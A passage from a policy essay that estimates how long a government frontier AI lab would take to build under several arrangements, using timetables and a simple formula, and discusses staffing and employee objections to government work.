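This arrangement would do without the existing companies in terms of control, because no AI company would run the lab and no commercial interests would influence its decisions. But the lab would depend entirely on people, tools and habits that OpenAI or Anthropic had built up, so its success would not be evidence that a government could assemble a frontier team itself, which is what the usual objection denies. A government also can't choose to start this plan, because it depends on a company needing a rescue, and in December 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

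### A timetable for the illustrative lab

Suppose Congress passes a law today for a lab with 300 core researchers and engineers, and the sponsoring department sets it up as a new FFRDC.

| Stage | Months after the law | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Notices, review and choice of operator | 0–17 | The cybersecurity centre took 17 months |
| Ordering and installing the chips | 3–18 | A guess that allows for purchasing rules and a power supply |
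| First 50 senior people arrive | 17–21 | Assumes that the operator finds candidates before it has the contract |
| Growing to 300 and training smaller models | 21–30 | Assumes slightly faster progress than DeepSeek's, which took about a year to get from its 67-billion-parameter model to V3 |
| First full training run | 30–33 | Assumes three months |
| Post-training and testing | 33–37 | Tülu 3 took about four months |

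The first full training run would begin two and a half years after the law, and the model would be finished seven months later. If senior staff needed Top Secret clearances, an average wait of 243 days would just fit between their arrival and the start of the run.

The frontier would move a long way in that time. If Congress had passed such a law in June 2024, the lab would be starting its first full run in December 2026. In June 2024, nobody had released a reasoning model, and AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code. It now writes most of it. A hiring plan from 2024 would have called for too many programmers and too few people to build practice environments for reinforcement learning.

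The cluster could also be out of date. If the largest training runs use four times as much computing each year, roughly as they did in the years up to 2024, they grow about 23-fold in 27 months. A cluster that matched the frontier when the department ordered it in month 3 would be far behind it by month 30. The department should wait until about month 15 to place the main order, and rent chips for the smaller models. The largest runs would still grow almost sixfold before the lab's own run began, so the department would have to size the order for the frontier it expected by then.

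The lab's researchers would keep learning from published work and new recruits while the lawyers and builders finished, so its first model need not be two and a half years out of date. If the model were eight months behind on release, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro was, it would match the best models of month 29. Whether that was good enough would depend on what the government wanted the model for.

### How much faster would an existing AI company be?

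The same timetable can be worked out for the other arrangements. Let *L* be the months until the operator can start hiring, *H* the months it takes to assemble the core of a team, *P* the months of practice on smaller models and *C* the months until the cluster is ready. The first full run can start in month:

max(*L* + *H* + *P*, *C*)

For the new FFRDC this is max(17 + 4 + 9, 18) = 30 months. All the figures below are guesses except the 17 months, but they show which delays matter.

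| Arrangement | *L* | *H* | *P* | *C* | Full run starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New FFRDC | 17 | 4 | 9 | 18 | Month 30 |
| New division of a national laboratory | 4 | 6 | 9 | 18 | Month 19 |
| New nonprofit | 6 | 4 | 9 | 18 | Month 19 |
| Smaller AI company, bought by the lab | 9 | 3 | 4 | 18 | Month 18 |
| Nationalised incumbent, most staff stay | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Month 12 |
| Nationalised incumbent, many leave | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Month 21 |
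| Incumbent under contract, new government cluster | 6 | 2 | 1 | 18 | Month 18 |
| Incumbent under contract, its own cluster | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Month 9 |

If the government insists on a new cluster of its own, hiring OpenAI saves only a month compared with funding a new nonprofit, because both have to wait for the chips. Hiring OpenAI saves ten months if it can use its existing data centres. Much of an existing company's speed advantage therefore comes from its computers, and a government that already had a large cluster could reduce that advantage by starting a nonprofit's practice runs early.

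An incumbent would also be more likely to succeed on the first attempt. A new team's first full training run might go badly, and repeating it could add six months. An incumbent could also install its current model on the lab's first day, much as several companies have installed theirs on the Pentagon's classified networks, but a government can already buy that service without building a lab.

Hiring an incumbent doesn't remove the legal work. In both of the federation's examples, creating an FFRDC took about a year or more even though the operator, MITRE, was experienced. If OpenAI ran a new FFRDC, *L* would be 17 months and the first full run would start in month 20, assuming OpenAI could satisfy the conflict-of-interest rules at all.

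An AI company operating the lab would also have to find staff. If a quarter of Anthropic's 5,300 employees build models, 300 people would be 23% of its model builders. Few companies would take that many people off their own products while competing with Google. An AI company would more likely send a small group of experienced people and recruit the rest, as a university would have to.

If an AI company ran the lab, some of its employees would refuse to take part. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, a tiny share of Google's staff, but the company decided not to renew the contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 began with the company's limits on military use, so a government can't assume that an AI company will accept every task.

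Other employees are willing to do government work. According to Small Wars Journal, cleared Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA, where they help test and secure commercial models. A company could staff a public lab with volunteers like these and keep the objectors on other work. Employees who disliked the contract itself could still leave, even if nobody asked them to work on it. A university or new nonprofit would lose some candidates for the same reasons, but it would lose them before they joined, and its hires would know from the start who they were working for.
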